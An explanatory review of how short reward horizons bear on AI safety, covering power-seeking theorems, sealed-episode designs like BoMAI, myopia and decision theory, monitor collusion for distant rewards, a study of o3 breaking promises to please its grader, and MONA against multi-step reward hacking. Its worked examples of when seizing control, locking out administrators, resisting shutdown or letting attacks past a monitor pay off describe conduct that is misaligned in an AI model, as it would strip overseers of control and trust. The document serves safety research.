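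The paper proposes two remedies, raising the reward for safe outcomes instead of the penalty for bad ones, or lengthening the horizon. The first is sure to work only if the agent has a safe action whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the risky one. The horizon in this model applies to both the agent's search and its objective. It may be short, the paper notes, because the designers set it that way or because the agent lacks the computing power for a longer one. In the second case, changing the objective would not be enough.

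The team also tested several language models available in early 2025 on the coin game. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all reason at length before answering, chose the golden coin in the three-round game and the silver coin in the ten-round game. Two models without such reasoning chose silver both times. The paper presents these results as qualitative, and they include at least one error. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted a full loss of 10 from a budget of 1, although it had capped the loss correctly in the three-round game. Its switch to silver is therefore weak evidence that the longer horizon changed its decision. When the team told the three reasoning models to answer the three-round question quickly, without thinking, they all chose silver.

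## Short-horizon agents and the incentive to gain power

A short horizon can lead an agent to take reckless risks, but it is also the basis of a well-known argument that such agents are safe. Money, computing capacity and access to other people's accounts help with almost any objective, so a capable agent may have an instrumental incentive to acquire them, whatever its designers wanted. But gaining power usually takes effort or resources now and brings benefits later. An agent whose objective doesn't count those later benefits has no reason to use effort or resources in this way.

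### Power as an investment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this argument to AI systems that plan well, understand what power over people would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion. With a long horizon, such a system has time to gain and use power that people haven't offered it. Temporary sacrifices can also be worthwhile for it, such as behaving well throughout testing so that its developers will deploy it. A system with short-term objectives is "on a much tighter schedule", so it has less reason to deceive people or collect resources.

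Carlsmith is writing about objectives, so the reward horizon is the one that has to be short. The system might be able to plan decades ahead and know exactly how to take over a company, but it would have no reason to do so if all the benefits came after the period its objective covers.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman are more confident in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, where they argue that AI systems with short-term goals "cannot by design have any long-term goals", including taking over the world. Short-term goals include designing a bridge or winning a game of chess, while long-term goals include maximising a company's value over the next decade. People can judge a bridge design on its own merits, but someone has to carry out a ten-year strategy before people can judge it with confidence. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example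 by driving a car or trading shares, and Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's usefulness will come from them.

They also expect people with short-term AI to compete well against an AI that plans for the long term, because skill helps less the further ahead anyone tries to predict, as with weather forecasts. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. As evidence they cite Swedish army test scores, in which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. These scores show that companies don't choose their leaders mainly for test ability, but they are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

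The claim about short-term systems depends heavily on a definition. Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if its horizon is similar to that of taking over the world, so a system with only short-term goals almost by definition can't aim at a takeover. The definition doesn't specify how long it takes to gain a dangerous amount of power. Their examples of the necessary steps, such as founding companies and winning political campaigns, are slow. But they also expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short tasks, including hacking. Hacking can be a very fast way to gain power. They answer that people will also use short-term AI for defence, for instance to write software with a mathematical proof of its security.

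Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives might well help, but he sees two problems with relying on them. First, people want help with long-term projects, such as running factories and companies, and competition will push them to automate more of this work. Second, developers mostly don't write an AI system's objective directly. They train the system until it behaves well, and it may end up with an objective that extends further into the future than they intended. Training on tasks with many steps seems especially likely to produce long-term objectives. Carlsmith adds that a short horizon is a fairly coarse property, so it may be easier to instil and check than most other properties.

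Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals. They also argue that reinforcement learning works poorly over long horizons. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of attempts get through 50 steps to a reward, so the agent has very little to learn from. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. Companies now routinely use it to train language-model agents, so this obstacle is less reassuring than it was.

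### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a mathematical theory of when agents seek power. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

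Here V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s, as before, and E averages over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a lobby. From the lobby, it must enter one of nine rooms and stay there forever. At each step it earns the reward of the state it is in, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward. Being in the lobby has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine. Neither figure depends on the discount factor γ.

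Whether the robot goes after the extra power does depend on γ. It does best to switch itself off if

R(off) > (1 − γ) × R(lobby) + γ × R(best room)

The robot switches itself off with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ. With γ close to 1, this happens only about 10% of the time, when being off has the highest reward of the ten possible final states. The probability rises to 14% for γ = 0.9 and 30% for γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 it is 50%, because the robot compares only the rewards of the next state, so the nine rooms make no difference. The lobby still gives the robot more power, but the robot has no use for it. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a completely greedy agent in their own example. So far, this supports the investment argument.

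Their theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, so the rewards don't need to be random. Suppose the robot cares only about its long-run average reward and prefers to be off. If the rewards for being off and for the first room are swapped, it will prefer to stay on. Every reshuffling that makes switching off best therefore has a partner that makes staying on best, so staying on is best in at least half the cases. Turner's follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a small example with four possible final states. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

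These results about shutdown apply to an agent that maximises average reward, which is the limiting case as γ approaches 1. This agent has an endless reward horizon and ignores anything temporary, such as one bad step in the lobby. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ slightly below 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Some theorems hold for every γ from 0 to 1, but they require a symmetry that is hard to satisfy. The options that follow one action must include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other. The robot's choice lacks this symmetry because switching off puts it in its final state after one step, while reaching a room takes two. If the robot could also stay in the lobby forever, the symmetry would hold, and staying on would be favoured for any γ between 0 and 1, though possibly by very little. With random rewards and γ = 0.1,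 it would be better about 54% of the time.

This small effect matters for the investment argument, which covers only power that requires an agent to give up something now or wait a long time for the benefit. Some power requires neither. For example, an agent that earns reward at each step loses its next reward if someone switches it off, so even an agent that considers only the next few steps can have a reason to avoid shutdown.

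The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states and can fully observe the current state. They cover where patient agents tend to end up more than how they get there. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they add that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. The follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the requirements of optimality and full observability. It relies instead on *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes.

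### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems give little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. He thinks those fears require proof that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

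Two of Thorstad's objections concern the gap between the mathematics and this claim. The first is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without harming anyone. The second is that the theorems use a simple reinforcement learning model of agents, although an agent able to defeat humanity would presumably be sophisticated enough to understand the reasons against doing so. Thorstad thinks the argument works only for agents with severe moral deficits, and that its supporters have to show why AI systems would have them.

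He also objects to counting reshufflings, because designers don't hand out rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reshufflings of a correct moral ranking would put one of the three bad options first, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to choose one.

One of his objections replaces the "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the robot's Dreamland has 90 states, an average-reward robot will prefer it to the nine rooms in 90 out of 99 cases. Defenders of the theorems could reply that an agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same and treat them as one. But then the number of states no longer predicts what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown depended on that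 number. If defenders instead accept that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

The original papers contain partial answers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The follow-up speculates that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so the results might carry over to real systems. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what the theorems prove and needs its own argument.

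Dreamland is a convincing objection to treating the fractions in these theorems as probabilities, because the fractions depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. But an agent still loses reward by being shut down if its objective counts rewards it could have earned by staying on. Whether it does depends on the agent's reward horizon, and Thorstad's summary partly obscures this. He applies the theorem that holds for every discount factor to shutdown in the paper's main example, but that example lacks the necessary symmetry, for the same reason as the robot's choice. Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result only for average reward.

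### How short is short enough

The investment argument doesn't need any counting of reward functions. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step indefinitely. Alternatively, it can spend k steps gaining control of something, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn R per step. With discounting, carrying on as before is worth 1/(1−γ) and taking control is worth γᵏR/(1−γ), so control pays if

γᵏR > 1

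If the agent instead counts exactly T steps, carrying on is worth T and taking control is worth (T − k)R. Control then pays if

T > kR / (R − 1)

| Steps to gain control (k) | Reward per step afterwards (R) | Control pays if γ is above | Control pays if T is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.98 | 112 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.79 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 11 |

With R = 10, an agent that counts only five steps has no reason to start a ten-step takeover, but it has a strong reason to start one that takes a single step. A horizon is therefore short only relative to how fast the agent can gain power. Carlsmith notes that the timespans "short enough to be safe" can change with what an agent can do in them. In another context, he gives the example that most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a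 billion-dollar cheque.

An agent can become dangerous in this way without any change to its objective. With γ = 0.7 and R = 10, it does not seek control if gaining it takes seven steps or more. A software upgrade that makes the agent faster, or a password left where the agent can find it, might reduce the time to six steps, and taking control would then be the better choice. Any fixed limit on an agent's horizon, including a legal one, can become too loose in the same way. Carlsmith also mentions that an agent could tamper with the clock that measures its horizon.

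As the last row of the table shows, an agent with a hard cut-off never gains from control that takes T steps or more to acquire, however large R is. A discounting agent can gain from such control if R is large enough. At γ = 0.8, for example, the effective length is only 5 steps, but the agent will work for ten steps without reward to earn ten times as much afterwards.

Security measures can help by making success less likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and failure leaves the agent with nothing, pR replaces R in both conditions. With k = 10, R = 10 and an even chance of success, γ has to be above 0.85, or T at least 13. These thresholds are only slightly higher than before, so for a prize this large, making control slower to gain helps more than halving the chance of success.

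A hard cut-off is also a weaker safeguard if the agent can gain power in stages. Suppose the ten-step project is split into ten one-step investments, each of which raises the agent's income by about 26%, so that together they still multiply it by 10. An agent that looks five steps ahead and replans at every step will make the first investment, because one step without income followed by four at 1.26 times the original income is worth slightly more than five steps at the original income. It then faces the same choice at a higher income and makes the second investment, and so on through all ten. It ends up with ten times its original income, although it would have refused the same project as a single block. With discounting, the agent takes the project only if γ is above 0.79, whether or not the project is split.

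A short horizon also makes an agent harder to deter. Barak and Edelman list deterrence as one of the main ways to stop bad actors, along with prevention and teaching them better values. A punishment deters an agent only if it arrives within the agent's reward horizon, and even then the agent ignores any rewards it would lose beyond that horizon. Suppose an agent normally earns 1 per step. It can spend one step taking control and then earn 10 per step, but overseers permanently shut it down after two steps in control, so it earns 20 in total. An agent that counts 100 steps doesn't take control, because it would earn 100 by carrying on as normal, but one that counts only ten steps would earn just 10 that way, so it takes control and accepts the shutdown.

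In this example, the agent does better by taking control if its cut-off is from 2 to 19 steps, or if γ is between about 0.10 and 0.95. An agent below that range is too short-sighted to benefit from control, while one above it has too much to lose. Shortening the agent's horizon from 100 steps to ten would therefore make it more dangerous.

### Power that outlasts its purpose

So far this section has covered whether an agent has a reason to gain power. The consequence horizon concerns how long other people have to live with the result. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes on a shared server and changes the administrator passwords so that nobody can interrupt it. Its objective counts nothing after those ten minutes, so it has no use for lasting control of the server, but the administrators are still locked out the next day.

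Carlsmith notes in a footnote that agents with long-term objectives are more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, whereas short-term agents are more likely to give it up once they are "done with it". Giving up power could mean no longer defending it, or handing it back. A short reward horizon is a good reason to expect the first. After ten minutes, the agent on the server gains nothing by resisting an administrator who resets the passwords. But it also gains nothing by restoring them itself, and it has a reason not to if doing so takes any effort during the ten minutes that count.

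The agent also has to reach a point where it is done. It will if its objective covers nothing after a fixed time, as when its reward ends with its episode, but not if its horizon moves forward with it, as in Holtman's design. An agent that always counts reward over just the next two steps, and earns 10 per step with control and 1 without it, loses 18 by giving up control. It faces the same loss at every later step, so it keeps control for as long as it runs, which could be years.

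Even if the agent does lose interest, what happens next depends on the kind of power it took. Servers it rented for an hour go back to their owner automatically. Changed passwords stay in place until someone resets them, which could take minutes or days. If the agent deleted the only copy of an encryption key, nobody may ever recover the encrypted data. Someone else could also use what the agent abandons, such as stolen login details it left on a public website.

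Carlsmith's observation is therefore most reassuring when the agent's objective has a definite end, its power lapses without upkeep, and the people it displaced can still take back control. Designers can arrange some of this, for example by issuing login details that expire after an hour and keeping the recovery keys where the agent can't reach them. These measures shorten the consequence horizon even if the agent's objective is longer-term than its designers intended.

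## An agent rewarded only within a sealed episode

An agent has no use for power after the point where its objective ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) built a complete design around this idea, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worried that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agent could take over the source of its own reward, set the reward to the maximum and remove anyone able to interfere. Doing so would be optimal under its objective.

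Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model that practical designs might later approximate.

### The room, the operator and the door

BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward it expects in the current episode. It learns from earlier episodes but gives no weight to rewards in later ones.

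The computer and the operator are in a sealed room with one door, and no information can leave while the door is shut. To get out, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining steps receive zero reward. An operator must return to start the next episode, and the door then locks again.

The episode ends before the door opens, so no errand the operator runs outside can raise the agent's rewards. If the door could open with ten steps left, the agent might persuade the operator to run an errand that would raise its rewards in those steps.

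Cohen and colleagues also sketch a room that might meet this standard. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. A rise in pressure in either vacuum erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. They think a nation or a large company could afford it, and that the operator would face less risk than a coal miner.

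### Why outside events cannot raise the reward

The safety argument is that BoMAI has no instrumental incentive to change the outside world. It optimizes only for reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has already given every reward for that episode. Changing the outside world therefore can't increase that reward.

The cut-off and the sealed room are both needed. If an agent counted only one day's reward but had an internet connection, it could spend the morning breaking into the computer that records its reward and collect the maximum all afternoon. If it were in the sealed room but counted the rewards of all future episodes, it could persuade today's operator to do something outside that makes tomorrow's rewards higher, such as finding a more generous operator.

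Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The reward is the operator's judgement, but it is also a number in the computer's memory, and someone could change that number after the door opens. An agent that took the stored number to be its real reward might trick the operator into starting an outside process that ends with someone changing the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits both ideas of its reward.

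The solution is to bias the agent towards the harmless idea. BoMAI considers a huge range of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards. It plans with the one it currently finds most probable. Other things being equal, a model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

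Memory used between episodes carries no penalty. If outside events can't affect the current rewards, a model can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world. If tampering with the outside world could change those rewards, the model has to compute the outside events during the episode to predict the rewards, which should take more memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

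The proof and the room depend on these assumptions:

- The true world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can raise its current reward through outside events uses more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut. This relies on further assumptions about physics, for example that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes.

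The memory assumption needs the most support. Cohen and colleagues found that in ten simulated control tasks, successful agents tended to have larger networks in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept. They compared models of different environments, whereas the assumption is about two models of the same world, one of which tracks more of it.

"Asymptotically" in the paper's title is also a serious qualification, because the theorem doesn't specify how many episodes will pass before BoMAI becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues plausibly expect, but don't prove, that it will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. It could learn about the door from episodes in which a human mentor chooses the actions, though these become rarer over time.

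### What happens after the operator leaves

The episode limits BoMAI's reward horizon, and the room limits its effects while the episode lasts. Neither limits the effects of its output after the operator leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues imagine BoMAI proposing groundbreaking cancer research. Suppose it recommends a drug that damages patients' hearts ten years later. The operator rewarded the proposal because it was convincing, and the harm to patients can't change that reward. BoMAI had no reason to cause the damage or to prevent it. Its reward horizon may have been an afternoon, but the consequence horizon of its advice is decades.

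Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can experiment until the system works. For example, after discovering a faulty answer, a team could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal, and so become better judges. This works for mistakes people notice in time to undo, but it wouldn't help if the first faulty answer led them to take an irreversible action, such as releasing an engineered organism.

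They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They mainly reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This is a good answer to an open threat, but a weaker one if the operator carries out a harmful plan without knowing it, which they also mention as a possibility.

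### A button that costs the next episode

An agent that cares only about the current episode may still behave as if later episodes matter. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that, when pressed, gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should apparently always press it.

They chose this example because refusing to press resembles a kind of deception. An AI system that hides its real aims during training may give up some reward now to advance those aims later. If a short reward horizon reliably made agents press the button, it might also rule out this kind of deception. Xu and Hubinger give several reasons why it might not.

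One reason is that the agent's choices in different episodes are correlated. The agent in each episode knows it is nearly identical to the one before, so it can infer that if it presses, its predecessor probably did too. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press and 0 if none do. An agent that reasons this way will refrain, because refraining is evidence that its predecessor also refrained and so spared it the penalty.

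The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Let p be the chance that the previous agent pressed if this one presses, and q the chance that it pressed if this one refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10q, so refraining looks better whenever p − q is above 0.1.

The reward horizon in this argument is still a single episode. The agent refrains for the sake of its own reward in the current episode, and the later agent's benefit is a side effect. Whether it refrains depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to get from beliefs and goals to a choice. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its actions cause. It presses, because nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did.

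Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest giving agents a deliberately "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent using it can see that cooperative agents often do better, and so has a reason to turn itself into one.

### Not knowing which step it is

Xu and Hubinger change the button in their argument from uncertainty. Pressing it still gives the agent +1 immediately, but the −10 now goes to every agent past step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press, but one that doesn't know its step might already be past step 1,000 and would then receive the penalty itself.

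If the chance of being at a penalised step is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p on average, so the agent refrains only if p is above 10%. Suppose it knows how long the run will last but thinks it is equally likely to be at any step. It presses in a run of 1,100 steps, where the chance that it is past step 1,000 is about 9%, but refrains in a run of 1,200 steps, where the chance is about 17%.

This argument works for an ordinary agent that cares only about the present step and only about what its action causes. A reliable clock would solve the problem in the example. For a real AI system, the corresponding question is whether it is in training or in use, and developers often want their tests to look like real use.

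Xu and Hubinger suggest that BoMAI might escape the problem because it plans with only its most probable world-model. If that model places it before step 1,000, BoMAI would press, even if other models with a combined probability of 17% placed it later. A commenter on the post points out that this doesn't help an agent that thinks it is *probably* in a situation its designers didn't intend, such as a simulation.

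### Short-sighted training and short-sighted goals

We have assumed so far that the agent seeks reward. BoMAI's designers can guarantee this because its algorithm explicitly maximises the total reward in the current episode. Developers of neural networks usually can't, because they don't write a network's objective directly.

Xu and Hubinger therefore distinguish *myopic training*, which scores an action only by its near-term results, from *myopic cognition*, in which the system's own goals concern only near-term results. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and they add that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Myopic cognition wouldn't guarantee safety either, because any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal. For example, an agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. They think such contrived goals are unlikely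 to matter in practice.

Even the length of an episode is hard to determine from the outside. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. Its length depends on which consequences can affect the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the network.

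If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, for instance, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens afterwards can affect the gradients. It could be much shorter. But a model can learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. If training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the model might learn to want as many coins as possible for all time, since a model with that goal could score just as well. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion years.

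The intuitive episode can also be shorter than the incentivised one. Carlsmith describes a problem much like the button, in which each day an agent can either take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, but whether training teaches the agent to ignore later days depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple agents trained with *policy gradients*, which make an action more likely if reward follows it within the episode, learned to take the +1. But some agents trained with *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, gave to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore later episodes.

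The original button example suggests how this can happen. A Q-learning agent that presses day after day keeps receiving −10 for the previous day's press, so its estimate for pressing falls. During a run of days without pressing, its estimate for refraining recovers. The estimates come to reflect the correlation between neighbouring days, which the agent in Xu and Hubinger's first argument also picks up, although the Q-learning agent doesn't reason about its copies.

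Selection between agents can have a similar effect. If developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to do well in the last. Carlsmith notes that this pressure may be much weaker than the pressure from gradients. He recommends examining a training process in detail, and testing it, before assuming its episodes are as short as they look.

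A reader commenting on Carlsmith's report suggests defining an episode as everything that lies on a causal path from an action to its reward. This definition covers space as well as time, and it fits BoMAI's design well. The design is meant to keep every such path inside one room and to cut them all when the door opens.

### Agents that serve a single action

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which Mallen wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also defines an episode by its reward, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the work and the check are two episodes. If one reward depends on several conversations, those conversations belong to the same episode.

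Mallen is concerned with models that have learned to want success in training for its own sake. If such a model seeks reward on the episode, the danger depends largely on how much it can do before the reward arrives. A model rewarded after building one training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower people first, but taking over becomes a much more realistic way to secure a high reward if the model thinks of its whole deployment as one long episode. Carlsmith likewise expects models that seek reward on the episode to try to seize the reward process if this would increase their reward within the episode.

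Mallen describes another possibility, a model that chooses each action to maximise that action's own *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. In basic policy-gradient training, the adjustment for an action depends on this return. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so this model behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two differ when training gives different actions different credit, as one-step training with approval reward can.

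An agent rewarded only within a sealed episode doesn't necessarily have a short reward horizon, because an action's return can include a reward at the end of a long episode. Such an agent may be less dangerous because its actions share fewer goals. Taking over with one action would be nearly impossible, so many actions would have to contribute, but the incentives discourage each contribution. An action that helps with a takeover risks discovery, while the others benefit even if they contribute nothing. The actions that finally control the reward system also don't increase their own return by rewarding the earlier ones that helped.

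Mallen finds these obstacles only slightly reassuring. Once some actions control the reward system, rewarding the others would require almost no sacrifice, so even a slight concern for them could be enough to make cooperation work. Xu and Hubinger's argument from correlated choices applies here too, with single actions in place of episodes.

Limited goals have a practical advantage when one copy of a model monitors another. If the two copies are in different episodes, a reward-seeking monitor gains nothing by covering for the other copy and may earn a reward by reporting it. Mallen expects this to work until the other copy can produce attacks that developers wouldn't recognise even on careful inspection. After that, the monitor has no reason to expect a reward for reporting them.

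### Rewards from the distant future

A reward-seeker might also respond to people or AI systems that gain power long after its episode ends. Mallen's later Redwood Research post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, outlines the argument. Whoever ends up in power would need few resources to reward past actions that helped them. They could find the record of an old episode and train on it with a high reward, or simulate the model in its original situation and reward the copies that helped. A model that expects this has a reason to help them now, even if they never communicate with it. Mallen considers this plausible but quite uncertain.

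Both methods exploit weaknesses described earlier. Retraining on an old record is like changing the number in BoMAI's memory after the operator has left. Simulating the model makes it unsure where in time it is, like the agent that might be past step 1,000. Neither method requires the model to optimize for a later episode, because a rule that only this episode's reward counts doesn't limit *when* someone can set that reward.

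A small chance of such a reward could be enough to make the model help an attacker if helping doesn't lower the reward it expects from its developers. Suppose a monitor can receive a reward between 0 and 1, and expects 0.9 from its developers whether or not it lets through an attack they can't recognise. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker will later raise its reward to 1, the expected reward for letting the attack through is 0.901. If the developers would recognise the attack and give the monitor 0, it would need more than a 90% chance of the later reward. Better checking by developers therefore weakens distant incentives to misbehave as well as ordinary ones. Mallen also suggests not keeping the monitor's records, so that nobody can retrain on that episode.

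A short-term goal may also fail to last. If a model has a small long-term goal alongside its desire for current reward, Mallen expects the long-term goal to have an advantage when the model reflects on what it wants. Only the long-term goal gives the model a reason to make sure its later versions share that goal.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to measure whether training makes models care about what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points during reinforcement learning. These versions had received no safety training.

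A model that wants to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, usually behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend. The two differ only when the grader and the developers want different things. The team created such conflicts by changing what the models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If f is a feature of the model's behaviour, the measure is

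rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when the other authority wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model sides with the grader over another authority, which could be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Most tests used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

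The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. With about 300 runs for each condition, the models broke their promise at these rates:

| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
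|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one OpenAI's leadership and one users. The method generally identified the right authority for the first two. The version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four evaluations, which the team attributes mainly to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In a shorter account, *Measuring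 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team notes that this difference matches Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had learned to hack.

The study doesn't measure how far into the future these models' goals extend. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count two kinds of model as reward-seeking. One wants the grader's approval for its own sake and may care about nothing after the episode. The other wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and its goals could extend decades ahead. Both would break the promise if they believed the grader rewarded doing so. They would behave differently once graders could no longer affect anything the second model cared about, because it would then have no reason to keep pleasing them.

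The tests also never make a model choose between reward now and reward later. Højmark and colleagues suggest their method could measure other traits. One way to study reward horizons would be to use a version of Xu and Hubinger's button. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a coding style earns reward in the current task but loses more reward in the next, and teach another copy only about the immediate reward. If the first copy avoided the style and the second used it, the model might have a reward horizon longer than one task. Or it might be reasoning about its own copies, so the researchers would need a further test to distinguish the two explanations.

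## One-step training with a far-sighted judge

An agent that has to book travel or edit a company's code cannot work in a sealed room. For agents that act in the open, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the reward horizon short and having an overseer look ahead. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, was developed at Google DeepMind. It scores each action on its own, so later rewards do not influence how training adjusts that action. The overseer, either a person or another AI system, adds reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later.

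The target is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns the reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user instead of telling the truth. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward only together, such as switching off a check and then doing what the check would have caught. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks much harder to detect, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no person has seen before. They want to remove the incentive for such hacks even when nobody could recognise them.

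### Two training objectives

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action with the highest

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ]

where the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA pushes it towards the action with the highest

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval reward*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can take as long as they like over this estimate, and could commission a research project or open a prediction market, but they mustn't look at how the action turned out.

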